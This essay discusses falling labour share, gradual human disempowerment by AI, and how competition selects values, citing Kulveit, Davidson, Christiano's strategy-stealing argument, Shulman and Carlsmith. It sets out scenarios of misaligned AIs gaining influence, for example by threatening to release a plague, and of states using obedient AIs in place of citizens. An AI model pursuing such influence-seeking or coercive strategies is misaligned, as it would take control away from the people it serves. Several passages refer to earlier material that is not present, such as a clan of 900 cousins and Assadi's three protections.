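Most countries today combine fairly secure property with votes and taxes, and most adults still earn wages, so having more people still brings a group more resources. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), pay and benefits fell to just under half of gross domestic income in that quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which American workers received less than half.

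We can use this figure to estimate how much a group gains from having more members. If all workers earn the same, then:

group's share of income = L × (its share of workers) + (1 − L) × (its share of capital)

Here L is the labour share, the fraction of all income that goes to workers. Suppose a group has 20% of the workers and 5% of the capital. With L at 49.6%, it gets 12.4% of all income. If it doubles its number of workers while everyone else's stays the same, it gets about 19%. With L at 10%, the same doubling would raise its share of income only from 6.5% to 7.8%. If machines did everything, L would be close to zero, and extra members would bring the group almost no income except through votes and taxes.

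The labour share is only a rough guide, and it depends on who measures it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses a different definition, puts it at 53.0% for the same quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the Bureau's earlier figures as 63.9% at the start of 2000 and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Since the Bureau now calls 53.0% the lowest in the series, it must have revised the 52.8% upwards, so small changes from one quarter to the next mean little.

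The fall in the labour share is also not good evidence about AI, because most of it happened before today's AI existed. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI. The labour share counts a chief executive's salary as workers' income, and it leaves out public pensions, which also go to people because they are people. It can fall while wages rise, if profits rise faster.

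### If firms and states stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if L kept falling. They start from the claim that the labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century, which is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's figures since 2000, but their argument doesn't depend on the exact number. They think economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people to keep them going, and that competition will reward whoever manages without people.

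Economic competition would reward firms that hand decisions to AIs and don't slow them down with close supervision. AIs work without rest, firms can copy them, and firms don't have to pay them a minimum wage or make social security contributions. This shift can begin before AIs are good enough to do a job, because people who expect a machine to do it in ten years have less reason to train for it now. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people remain rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from a severe one, in which AIs outbid people for land and energy and people can't afford necessities.

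Cultural competition has always rewarded ideas that spread, whether or not they helped people. But an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AIs write, choose and pass on much of a culture, an idea could do great harm to people and still spread. Kulveit and colleagues think ideas that AIs easily understand and transmit might spread especially well. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

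States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave even selfish rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Oil-funded states, which political scientists call rentier states, can more easily neglect their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order, but an obedient AI would not. So a system in which every person has a vote may depend on the state's need for people, and it might not last once that need is gone.

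Redistribution doesn't fully solve this problem. If people live on state payments, they depend on the state more than before, and it depends on them less. The clan of 900 cousins would get half the country's income only while whoever commanded the police accepted the result of the vote.

The main criticism of this argument is that it doesn't explain how humans as a whole would lose out. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages will disappear, but replies that income will then go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that their AIs can invest it for them. Even if AIs earned wages, copying might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever was left. AIs might produce most of the culture, but people with money would still choose what to buy. Davidson agrees that states could neglect most of their citizens, but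 he doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let competition ruin them too, when truthful AIs could warn them and help them reach an agreement. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite technical success in alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

If the AIs are obedient, Davidson is probably right about who gets the money. But "human owners" includes firms and states as well as people, and it may be unclear whose values direct a firm or state. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how much they collect or how they spend it. A chief executive may have similarly little control if the board would replace anyone who put local jobs ahead of growth. The firm's AIs would then pursue growth, even though nobody in the firm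 would have chosen that goal alone.

A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that "corrigible" AIs, which let people correct them, would solve exactly this problem. They would help a principal who noticed that things were going wrong. But the discussion also includes the view that national pride and other shared ideas already drive much of AI development, and that people close to the work overestimate their control over it. A corrigible AI can't help much if its principal doesn't want to correct it.

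Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. People losing their incomes might interrupt this progress through strikes, sabotage or voting for a halt. They would have to act while firms and states still needed them, because a strike does not harm an employer who no longer needs the strikers' work.

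Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about what happens to the richest and most powerful people, but in both accounts most other people lose influence. Once wages are gone, being numerous gives people influence only under rules that protect that influence, and those rules need the support of people with wealth or force.

### Choosing the currency

Whoever makes the rules can decide what competition rewards. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson imagines descendants who live among mobs that punish anyone who breaks their norms. Selection would favour people who please the mobs. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people with influence over that government. Under an autocrat, it would favour people the autocrat liked, so the autocrat's tastes would affect which values survived. If the autocrat let only poets have children, for example, there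 would probably be more poets, or at least more people who could pass as poets.

In a later post, *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson partly changes his mind. He still expects our descendants to want long-term influence at some level, but he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. People declare values partly to show which allies they support, so different groups will declare different values, and these may be less alien than he had thought. The more closely others can watch what people do, the less their real priorities can differ from the ones they declare. So where success depends on allies, a value can survive because holding it makes someone a more trustworthy partner.

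Bostrom wants societies to use this power deliberately. Suppose an upload that outsources most of its mind earns £130 a day, and one that keeps its hobbies earns £100. A ban on outsourcing would protect the hobbyists but lose the extra output. A 25% tax would leave the outsourcers with £97.50, and the government could spend the revenue on the hobbyists. Outsourcing would continue wherever it was productive enough to be worth the tax. In biological terms, the tax changes the fitness function, the rule that determines which traits succeed.

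Bostrom claims that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could keep up such a policy, because it would have no outside rivals. If one country taxed its most productive residents to support its hobbyists, it would fall behind countries that cared only about output. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals, and in the long run the kinder country would become unimportant, disappear or give up its policy. It might drop the policy early if it foresaw this.

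How long this takes depends on how much the policy slows growth and how fast economies grow. Suppose two countries start out equal, and the policy reduces one country's growth by a thirtieth, from 3% a year to 2.9%. After about 700 years, when the rival's economy has doubled 30 times, the slower country's economy will be half as large. If economies doubled every year and the policy still reduced growth by a thirtieth, this would take 30 years.

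Some states have changed which values were advantageous to hold, even though they had rivals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes how the US government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Britain pressed many other countries to abolish the slave trade and slavery. The United States had plenty of rivals when it acted against polygamy, but it gave up little by doing so, and Britain was strong enough to impose abolition on others. These cases are some evidence that a state can change the rules while it still has rivals. They are weaker evidence about Bostrom's long run, which might last for many thousands of years.

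Two of Assadi's three protections, strong coordination among states and weapons that favour the defender, don't need a world government. But coordination isn't a clear exception to Bostrom's claim, because he defines a singleton broadly enough to include a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widespread moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A treaty that bound all the great powers forever would count as a singleton, so to that extent his claim is true by definition.

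Strong defence is a better counterexample. A country that nobody can invade could keep supporting its hobbyists even as its share of the world economy shrank towards zero, though it would still lose the race for unclaimed territory.

Assadi suggests estimating the chance that none of these protections will exist by multiplying three probabilities. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 50%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 60%, and the chance that defence is not strong enough when both are missing at 70%, which gives 21%. If competition always decides the future when all three protections are missing, the chance that humanity fails to choose its future is at least 21%.

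People inside a singleton could still compete for influence over whoever set the taxes, as the descendants Hanson describes do with their world government. Hanson thinks that only a strong government over a whole civilisation could stop the selection he describes, by stopping nearly all change. He rejects this solution because it would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens, and because without change the civilisation might slowly rot. Bostrom's earlier account addresses part of this worry, since his singleton could allow experiments and intervene only when one threatened its constitution.

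The singleton would also have to control colonies too far away to supervise. Bostrom proposes giving every colony ship a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, with checks that improve until the probability of defection approaches zero. But the probability also has to fall fast enough to keep the total risk small. Suppose the chance that a line of colonies defects is 1 in 1,001 in the first generation, 1 in 1,002 in the second, and so on. The chance that the line is still loyal after n generations is 1,000/(1,000 + n), which drops to one half after 1,000 generations and keeps falling towards zero. If the chance of defection instead started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every generation, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. With millions of lines, the checks would have to be better still, because a single line that defected and cared only about speed could restart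 the race for the stars.

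## Can a value be costly in one currency and free in another?

A line of colonies that cares only about speed has some advantage over one that also cares about something else, but the advantage may be too small to matter. In any currency, if acting on a value slows its holders' growth by a fraction s a year compared with rivals who lack it, the ratio of holders to rivals halves about every ln 2 / s years. That is about 69 years if s is 1%, 690 years if it is 0.1%, and 690,000 years if it is one in a million.

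### How small a cost is as good as none?

Hardly any value is exactly neutral in the Price equation's sense, but that test is too strict for most purposes. If a value's selective disadvantage, s, is one in a million per year and the competition lasts 10,000 years, its holders end up about 1% behind their rivals and then fall no further behind.

Chance can also mask a small disadvantage. *The Case for Junk DNA* credits Kimura, Ohta, King and Jukes with showing that slightly harmful or helpful gene variants behave like neutral ones if s, now measured per generation, is smaller than 1 divided by the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one, and it is usually much smaller than the actual population. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay that applies ideas about selection to AI, states the converse rule that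 selection can act on a difference only if s times the effective population size is at least 1.

Suppose a custom reduces its holders' number of heirs by one in a thousand. In an isolated valley with an effective population of 200, the product of population and disadvantage is 0.2, and chance will mostly decide whether the custom survives. In a country with an effective population of a million, the product is 1,000, and the custom will almost certainly decline. Selection can therefore begin to erode a value when many small communities merge into one large competition. But if the competitors are ten great powers, the same rough rule implies that selection would reliably act against only those policies that reduce a state's success by more than a tenth in each round.

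Luck also affects fortunes. Suppose the ratio between two families' fortunes moves up or down at random by about 10% a year. After t years, a yearly handicap of s adds up to about s × t, while luck adds up to only about 10% × √t, because good years partly cancel bad ones. The handicap exceeds the effect of luck after (0.1/s)² years, which is 100 years if s is 1% and 10,000 years if it is 0.1%. If each side had a hundred families with independent luck, the random part would at first be only a tenth as large, and a handicap of 0.1% would show after about a century.

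Even a neutral value can disappear. According to *Using equilibrium frequencies in models of sequence evolution*, a new neutral mutation in a population of N organisms, each with two copies of every gene, has a 1/(2N) chance of taking over. For a value that each person either holds or doesn't, the chance of taking over equals its current share. If 1% of people hold a neutral value and nobody new ever takes it up, it will eventually disappear 99 times out of 100. Rare variants are especially vulnerable because, as *Darwinism for the Genomic Age* explains, the few individuals that carry them may fail to reproduce. If a value has one holder, and each holder leaves a random number of successors averaging one, the value has about a 37% chance of being gone after one generation and an 84% chance after ten.

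Copying errors also erode neutral values, because selection doesn't correct those errors. If each heir has a 1% chance of losing a value and nobody picks it up again, half the lines that held it will have lost it after about 69 generations. The useless story in Hintze's language models shrank this way.

### Aims that can wait

In 2013 Paul Christiano argued that selection doesn't inherently favor selfish aims. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people, and a man wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she started making people happy right away, he would take everything else, so she will first gather resources just as he does, or join with others to stop him. Her aim is deferrable, meaning that she can put off spending resources on it until competition has ended or slackened.

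On Christiano's view, selection favours patient people, whatever else they want. Becker's and Blume and Easley's models give a similar result for wealth, but Christiano applies the idea to other currencies too. People who care about the distant future may have more children as a way to influence it, and people who care how government will look in a century can use their political influence for that instead of for victories today. A patient person will try to pursue whichever quantity is going to matter, but she can't always pursue all of them and may choose the wrong one. For example, a couple may raise eight children when wealth turns out to matter instead, or build up long-term savings when the future is decided by votes.

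Christiano admits that history doesn't look like this and offers two explanations. First, animals, including humans, mostly follow short-sighted drives instead of reasoning back from a distant goal, so evolution could get them to multiply only by giving them a taste for things that lead to multiplying. Similarly, organisations that like expansion for its own sake expand more easily than those that treat it as a means. Second, people pass on their values badly. The founder's foundation for rural schools can grow only by hiring, and over time its staff pull it back towards the values of the people available to hire. Obedient AIs that plan far ahead could remove both obstacles.

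In a later essay, Christiano turned this idea into the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever an AI with bad aims could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something equivalent and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, as they can with money in the bank but not with a half-built cathedral.

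The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In a symmetric game in which an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could have used it. Likewise, people with good aims need AIs that are as good at finding plans as their rivals' AIs, but they don't need to watch their rivals and imitate them.

Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with bad aims controls 1%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as capable as the AI, by symmetry they should end up with 99% of the influence. Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, whose *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* also shows its limits. In one of its games, each player picks one of several equivalent actions, and those who picked the most popular one share the prize. A coalition with just over half the players can make an action the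 most popular by agreeing on it beforehand. If there are 100 actions, each outsider has a 1% chance of guessing the right one, so the outsiders, who are almost half the players, can together expect at most 1% of the prize. Taylor's positive result is for large majorities, and it assumes that they know what the other players will do.

A value could therefore reduce its holders' resources only slightly and still lose them most of their influence, if that slight loss were just enough to turn their majority into a minority.

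### A trillionth of the speed

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman estimated how much a deferrable aim might disadvantage a civilisation in Hanson's race for the stars. He imagined two civilisations that start close together. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Each sends out probes that build more probes wherever they land.

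A probe needs an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that an instruction to eventually produce happy lives would add perhaps one part in a billion to that data. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light. Supernovas, meteorites and uneven distances between stars would matter far more.

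The lag somewhat understates the disadvantage, because faster settlers can also spread sideways into the slower settlers' path. On a flat front, a fractional speed advantage of s lets them push the border sideways by about √(2s) times the distance travelled. Over ten billion light years, an advantage of one part in a trillion moves the border about 14,000 light years, which is much less than the width of our galaxy. If Shulman's estimate were a million times too low, the border would move about 14 million light years, a small fraction of the journey. An advantage of 1% would move it about 1.4 billion light years.

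The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, so only those within some billions of light years are within reach. Over that distance, a disadvantage of one part in a trillion is too small to decide the race between the two civilisations. If the reachable universe were endless, any disadvantage would eventually be decisive. For civilisations that started ten light years apart, one part in a trillion would be decisive after a trillion trillion light years.

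The Eudaimonians would at first have to burn resources as wastefully as the Locusts to keep pace. Shulman argued that they could stop as the reachable universe filled up, since burning a star helps only while there is unsettled space left to reach. If they burned everything within half the distance they eventually reached and nothing beyond it, they would lose only an eighth of their settled volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

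Hanson replied that this could work if settlers were patient enough to compete as hard as anyone and to use a place only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human, and that error-correcting codes would protect a neutral aim from copying errors.

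Another reader objected that settlers might have to use all their resources to defend the places they captured. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make attack difficult, and that settlers who could not hold a star system for trillions of years could still use it up quickly for something they valued. He also thought that launching the first probes would take an enormous effort, and that people are more likely to make that effort for a future they want than for replicators that only spread. A value could therefore help get a probe built even if it adds a little to the probe's mass.

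### Costs that cannot wait

Somebody who wants a happy old age has to spend resources on it while she is old. Christiano's essay lists such preferences among eleven reasons strategy-stealing could fail. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, because people can then use the resources they have set aside for the long term to compete on equal terms. That seems right if they divide their wealth once and leave the long-term part to grow, but the disadvantage compounds if they draw on the whole fortune for comforts every year.

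Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has criticised the essay in detail, thinks that even a one-time loss could be serious. After enough thought, people might conclude that they should have cared much more about the long term. In that case, using resources for comforts was a mistake by their own standards, and it could have wasted much of the universe's potential value.

People also can't put off staying alive. An AI that wants only paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and humans can't make a matching threat. Christiano notes that the asymmetry could instead favor humans, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage and have their AIs revive them later, but most would hate the idea. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can also redirect it by changing the owner's mind. The owner could prevent this by no longer talking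 to other people, but that would be a large sacrifice.

Some people refuse to lie, steal or kill, whatever they might gain by it. They give up that gain each time an opportunity comes up, so they can't postpone the loss. Carlsmith also worries that the most competitive plan might involve suffering or tyranny, which would be bad even if good people carried it out and used the proceeds well. Wei Dai's example is a rival AI that gains resources by running huge numbers of suffering digital minds. The rival might choose this method because others would refuse to copy it, though Christiano was unsure whether that is possible. One of Christiano's readers gave the simpler case of a duel, in which it doesn't help to learn that the winning strategy is to shoot first.

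Caution can be an advantage if the competition lasts long enough, as it was when the Kelly bettors outlasted the gamblers who staked everything on each toss. But those gamblers ruined only themselves. Christiano includes recklessness on his list because losing some gambles, such as building a technology that could destroy the world, would kill the cautious too.

Taking time to think can also put people at an immediate disadvantage. Wei Dai doubted that people whose AIs stick to what they currently want could keep up with a rival AI that makes its own long-term plans. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may see that it is taking the better squares, but she can't stop it unless she lets an AI of her own play to win. Christiano answered that she need not tell her AI which business to start or which piece to move. She can tell it to gain flexible influence and keep her in control of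 that influence. This reply works well for money, since people already let fund managers invest for them without following every trade. It works less well for irreversible choices, because the AI can't make those choices for her and also keep her options open.

Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to use as a starting point. He also noted that a majority could often stop a minority instead of imitating it. Several of his readers looked at the same list of ways the assumption could fail and drew the opposite conclusion about it, partly because they were answering a different question. Someone with a long-term goal and no scruples about how to reach it loses very little from most items on the list, while someone who wants to live comfortably, talk freely and never deceive anyone may lose from nearly all of them.

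### Rivals who want the race itself

Carlsmith's "locusts" want growth for its own sake, so when they reach a new galaxy they might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would hate to do this, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

Paperclip maximisers and lovers of happiness could agree not to burn galaxies to outrun each other, since both would end up with more to use. Locusts have no reason to join such an agreement, because they want the burning and the race themselves and aren't putting off any other goal. Carlsmith therefore thinks that better coordination could solve many wasteful races but not a race with locusts. The alternative is to prevent locusts from arising or growing strong, and he finds it frightening how much control this might take.

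The damage the locusts would do depends on physics and warfare. If burning a galaxy barely increases their speed, Shulman's argument still holds and they gain almost nothing. If it makes them 1% faster, the sideways border moves a long way. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence and says people tell him "all the time" that they are sure about space warfare.

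A questioner asked Carlsmith whether strategy-stealing would fail in favour of bad values in particular, since bad agents might have scruples or vulnerabilities too. He conceded that his argument is a little "cheat-sy", because he gets to choose the rival from every possible set of values, and it would be surprising if none of them had an advantage over a given value. Real competition may never produce such a rival, which Carlsmith counts as a reason for hope.

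But locusts can also develop gradually. Carlsmith describes a constant pressure to start wanting useful things for their own sake. Suppose a family plans to save for 300 years and then build a great public garden. Heirs who enjoy saving will find the plan easier to follow than heirs who long for the garden. By the end, the family may have plenty of money and nobody who wants to spend it. The planned garden cost the family no money while they waited, but the waiting favoured heirs who didn't care about it. Hanson's remark about self-control is also relevant here. An obedient AI with fixed instructions might keep to the plan if the heirs couldn't change those instructions.

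### Patient people with other aims

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) criticizes Christiano's 2013 argument because, if competition favors patience, patient people will shape the future, and they may want terrible things. Christiano guessed that humanity's combined long-term wishes would be worse than his own by a factor of perhaps 10, and probably not 1,000. Crawford answers that religious and political fanatics also care strongly about the future.

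His model tracks the population shares of three groups, each of which spreads its values at a constant rate. Long-term thinkers whose values Christiano would share start with 1% of the population and a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start with 0.2% and a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The long-term thinkers grow to just over 20% and then shrink as the fanatics overtake them. Without the fanatics, they would have reached about 60% after ten steps.

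Crawford thinks fanatics spread well in times of fear and need, and less well in peace. In another version of the model, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, and each spreads at 0.8 the rest of the time. The group with a steady rate of 1.5 can outnumber each of them, even though at every moment one of them is spreading faster. So a value that recruits moderately well in all conditions can outlast one that depends on crises.

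In Crawford's model, fanatics win because they are better at gaining converts, and Crawford simply assumes each group's conversion rate. This is consistent with the claim that aims are neutral in a contest for wealth, but it shows that two equally patient groups can do equally well in wealth and very differently in number of members. Having more members may not make a group more influential, because Crawford defines a group's influence as its number of members multiplied by their average influence. Fanatics could be numerous but weak because they refuse to compromise, or few but powerful because they are willing to seize power by force.

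Crawford also doubts that people who care about the distant future will have more influence over it than people who don't. Those with the values Christiano favours tend to worry about unintended consequences and about whether their own values are right, so they hesitate before acting drastically. People pursuing short-term interests may not hesitate, and their actions can still have lasting effects, as in Crawford's example of Donald Trump's decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. Even if patience by itself increases people's influence, patient people may end up with less influence than impatient people if they are usually more cautious too.

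### Six values in four currencies

The table scores six values for principals who have equally good and obedient AIs and fairly secure property. "Free" means the cost is too small to matter over the period of competition.

| Value | Offspring | Copies | Resource share | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small families | Costly | Free | Free or better | Costly where people vote |
| Present enjoyment | Unclear | Costly | Costly | Usually costly |
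| Gifts to strangers | Nearly free | Costly | Costly, often deferrable | Can pay |
| A distant final aim | Free unless it replaces family | Free | Free | Depends on its appeal |
| Refusal of certain means | Depends on the means | Costly if it limits copying | Costly if rivals use them | Can cost or pay |
| Slow reflection | Costly for people who age | Free | Free except in a race | Costly if early choices bind |

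Small families leave fewer descendants, as the Swedish registers showed, and have fewer votes. Having a small family doesn't reduce the number of AI copies a principal can run, because that depends on computers. It may also save the family money, except where the state pays each person an equal share.

Money spent on enjoyment now can't buy shares or computers, so enjoyment reduces resources and copies. Its effect on offspring is unclear because some people spend their free time on their children, while others avoid having children to keep that time free. Enjoyment usually reduces influence because it takes time away from activities such as campaigning, but people also make friends and allies while enjoying themselves.

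In a rich country, giving money to strangers should hardly affect how many children the giver has, because wealth has little effect on family size there. It does leave less money for investment and computing. A donor can often invest the money first and help more people later, but not if the aim is to feed someone who is starving now. Gifts may bring influence if the recipients or onlookers come to trust the giver, but a secret gift to people far away brings none.

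A distant final aim comes closest to carrying no disadvantage in any currency. Someone who holds it can invest, run AIs and even raise children just as a rival would. They will have fewer children if devotion to the aim replaces family life, as it did for the founder. The aim's effect on influence depends on how easily other people adopt it. Christiano suggests that "maximize the complexity of the universe" might be easier to argue for than a subtler set of values, in which case its supporters could use a strategy of persuasion that others can't copy.

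Refusing to use certain methods can raise or lower the number of offspring, since people who refuse contraception tend to have more children and people who refuse fertility treatment may have fewer. A principal who won't create digital minds that might suffer will run fewer copies than one who doesn't care. In business, refusing to cheat costs money if rivals cheat and get away with it, but not if courts stop everyone from cheating. A reputation for keeping promises attracts allies, but they might not have time to help if an opponent is willing to strike first.

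Slow reflection leaves people with fewer descendants if they put off having children while they think, because a growing line with longer generations falls behind one with shorter generations, even when its families are just as large. Delay has almost no effect on the number of copies, because an owner who still has the computers can make a million copies within days. If property is secure, wealth can keep growing while its owner thinks. People who delay lose influence if others make the rules in the meantime and the rules are hard to change.

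Some philosophers have proposed that humanity should spend a long time working out what is valuable before it settles the universe. Toby Ord suggested centuries or more, and William MacAskill perhaps a million years. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, rejects the proposal. If humanity had no rivals, ships close to the speed of light and ten billion light years within reach, a delay of 10,000 years would lose it about three parts in a million of the space it could have settled. But if one group on Earth launches its ships in every direction a century before another, at the same speed, it gets to every star first. The second group then loses nearly everything through a delay that would have made almost no difference if it had been alone.
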